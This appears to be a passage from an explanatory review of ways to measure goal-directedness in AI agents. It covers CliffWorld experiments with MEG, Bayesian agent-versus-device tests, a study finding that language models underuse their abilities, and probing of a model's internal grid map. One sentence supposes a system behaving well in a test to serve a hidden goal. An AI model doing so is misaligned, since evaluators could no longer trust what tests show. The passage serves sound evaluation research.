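MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, with probability 0.3, wind also pushes the agent up one square. The goal square gives a reward of 10, a cliff square gives −10 and every other square gives −1.

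In the first experiment, the agent took a random action with probability ε and the best action otherwise. All scores are in nats. Scores for an unknown utility are averages over several runs, because each network starts with random parameters.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
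| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the behaviour becomes more random. At ε = 0.9, no utility function helps much in predicting the behaviour, because little of it is predictable.

The second experiment used the best policy throughout but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
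| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-utility score drops when more policies do well, because doing well is then weaker evidence of purpose. MacDermott and colleagues describe this score as decreasing with the size of the goal, although the scores they report rise slightly from three goal squares to four. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A narrower utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behavior better than the true reward does.

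With one goal square, the unknown-utility score is below the known one, which should not happen with a perfect search. The true reward depends only on the agent's square, so the network could have represented it and reached a score of 37.8. The gap shows how loose the lower bound can be, even on a grid of 40 squares.

The two tables also show that the known-utility score is sensitive to occasional random actions. The best policy scores 37.8, but taking one action in ten at random reduces this to 2.4, probably because the score depends only on average reward, and a random step beside a windy cliff can reduce that sharply. The score falls much less when the utility function is fitted to the agent's actual route.

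### What the score depends on

MacDermott and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the target includes the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Measuring how strongly a language model pursues the text it writes would therefore reveal nothing. If the analyst leaves out the variable that the system steers, the score may be misleadingly low. They therefore treat MEG as the evidence that a given set of variables provides, so a low score does not prove that a system has no goal.

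The score also depends on the situations the system encounters. Suppose two mice follow the same rule on every square of a maze except the entrance. One turns into a room where the rule leads straight to cheese, and the other turns into a room where the rule makes it wander at random. Their scores can be far apart even though the mice are almost identical. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) argues that any notion of goal-directedness must take into account what the system would have done in other circumstances, which MEG does not. MacDermott and colleagues suggest also computing MEG after interventions, but leave this to future work.

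More data from the same situations cannot fully solve the problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an observer can predict about an agent in a new environment, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. These bounds hold however much of the agent's past behaviour the observer has seen.

Computing MEG also requires access to the environment, because the analyst must find out what other policies would have achieved there, and records of the system's own behaviour do not provide this. The computation may take too long in large environments, and MacDermott and colleagues have so far tested MEG only on CliffWorld.

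Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a more general objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In one of their cases, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every policy is then equally good, so they argue that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the cheese. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These cases are a problem for the informal definition of MEG but not for the formula, which gives zero in both because every policy has the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that a score of zero for every behaviour means only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But zero here means that the goal doesn't help predict the mouse's behaviour, which is correct in both cases.

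Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals may predict the same movements. An analyst can try to tell them apart by changing the situation, for instance by swapping the cheese for bread, but he can always describe the goal in more detail. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that watch each other. If the second mouse has fixed habits, the analyst can treat it as part of the environment. If it responds to the first, he has to model the two as a game, and games soon become too hard to solve.

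They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective property and that a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Much of this is consistent with Dennett's view, on which MEG is based, but it means that a score has no clear meaning without its list of variables.

### Agent or mechanism?

MEG compares a goal only with random choice. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier compared it with a mechanical explanation. They consider two hypotheses, each with a prior probability of one half. A device follows a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. An agent chooses the best action for some goal with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise. Each hypothesis averages over many possibilities, all the rules in one case and all the goals and values of ε in the other. Bayes' rule then gives

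$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}.$$

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon was a possible goal, and the possible rules depended only on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. The table gives the negative log-probability of each path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

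| Path | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The roundabout path still favours the agent explanation over the device explanation by almost 100,000 to 1, because the balloon is hard to reach and no simple rule leads there. On another path, the triangle seems to switch goals and head for a second balloon. A model with one fixed goal explains this path worse than a device model does (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better), but a model that allows occasional changes of goal explains it much better (30.3).

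The two measures differ on the random path. MEG gives random behaviour a score of about zero. Orseau and colleagues' method must divide all the probability between two explanations, even though both are poor, and it assigns 0.92 to the device.

A system with a high MEG can still have a simple mechanism. A thermostat always switches the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so it gets the maximum MEG for keeping the temperature near its setting. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, still regard it as a borderline case, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

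The Bayesian answer depends on the priors. In their most general version, Orseau and colleagues allow every computable rule for devices and every computable goal for agents, and give shorter descriptions more weight. But a rule can contain a complete planning program, so any agent can also be described as a device, and that description is only slightly longer. To distinguish agents from devices, they suggest a prior that also penalizes long computations.

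A third measure separates a system's influence from its use of that influence. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines agency as the highest probability of reaching a goal under any policy minus the lowest. It gives each policy an intention quotient between 0 and 1 that depends on how close the policy comes to achieving the goal or avoiding it. On the icy floor, the mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.70 at best and 0.30 at worst, so its agency is 0.40. If the quotient is the position of the policy's probability within that range, a mouse that goes right 80% of the time has a quotient of 0.8. Unlike MEG, this measure gives a mouse that avoids the cheese a different value from one that seeks it.

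### Is it unable, or not trying?

Suppose a mouse always goes to the side where it smells cheese, but the smell indicates the correct side only 80% of the time. If the diagram has an information arc from the cheese's location to the mouse's choice, the mouse scores 0.19. If the arc comes from the smell instead, the mouse's policy is the best possible, and it scores 0.69. An analyst can account for poor senses by drawing the arc from what the system senses, but can't account for poor reasoning by changing the arcs.

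Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like MEG treat goal-directedness as task performance. For a known utility they are right, since the score depends only on average utility. They instead ask how much of its ability a system uses:

$$GD=\frac{E[R]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{able}}]-E[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

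R is the system's actual return, and R_able is the return it would get by making full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means the system makes full use of them, even if the result is poor.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, but the model could measure as often as it liked. In a separate test of how accurately it could measure, the model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy.

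With three blocks, for example, a random pair averages 15 centimetres. If a model's measuring skill would let it average 16.2 but its towers average only 15.9, its score is (15.9 − 15) / (16.2 − 15) = 0.75.

Most models did not use their full abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Two OpenAI models were almost perfect at building towers when told what to build, but no better than the others when they first had to plan the towers themselves, so they scored lower.

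The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only the task. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, but the model still performed well below its abilities.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. A model that was equally careless on both would seem less able than it is, so its score would be too high. A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block many times.

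Other measurements of language models cover different properties. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) studies which goals models choose when they can set their own. Most models preferred easy goals and repeated their choices more than people did. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the time horizon as the highest task difficulty at which a system still succeeds about half the time. This measure tracks how much a system can do on its own, but it doesn't define a goal or a belief.

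### Looking inside the system

A system can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings, and its behaviour alone may not reveal this. It might even behave well in a test because doing so serves some other goal it is pursuing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's internal activity as well as its actions.

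Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through grids to a goal square, with the whole grid visible to it. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of the runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training texts that keys in games are worth having.

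They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe classified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions but often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise internal representation of the grid, not from a lack of purpose.

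That figure needs some caution. On a grid with few walls, two of the four moves are often equally good, so even a wrong map would match some mistakes by chance. The model's moves also agreed slightly better with the true grid than with the reconstructed one. The match improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal.

Other researchers look for the goal inside the model. Rajcic and Søgaard report that Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to recognize goal-directed models from their internal activity, using models trained with sparse or dense feedback as examples. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for an internal state that represents a model's current sub-goal while the model writes code. It warns against relying on what a model writes about its goals, because language models learn to imitate people. According to the account it cites, a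 real goal state should last while the system pursues the goal and disappear once the system has achieved the goal or found it impossible.

Finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to match a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer.
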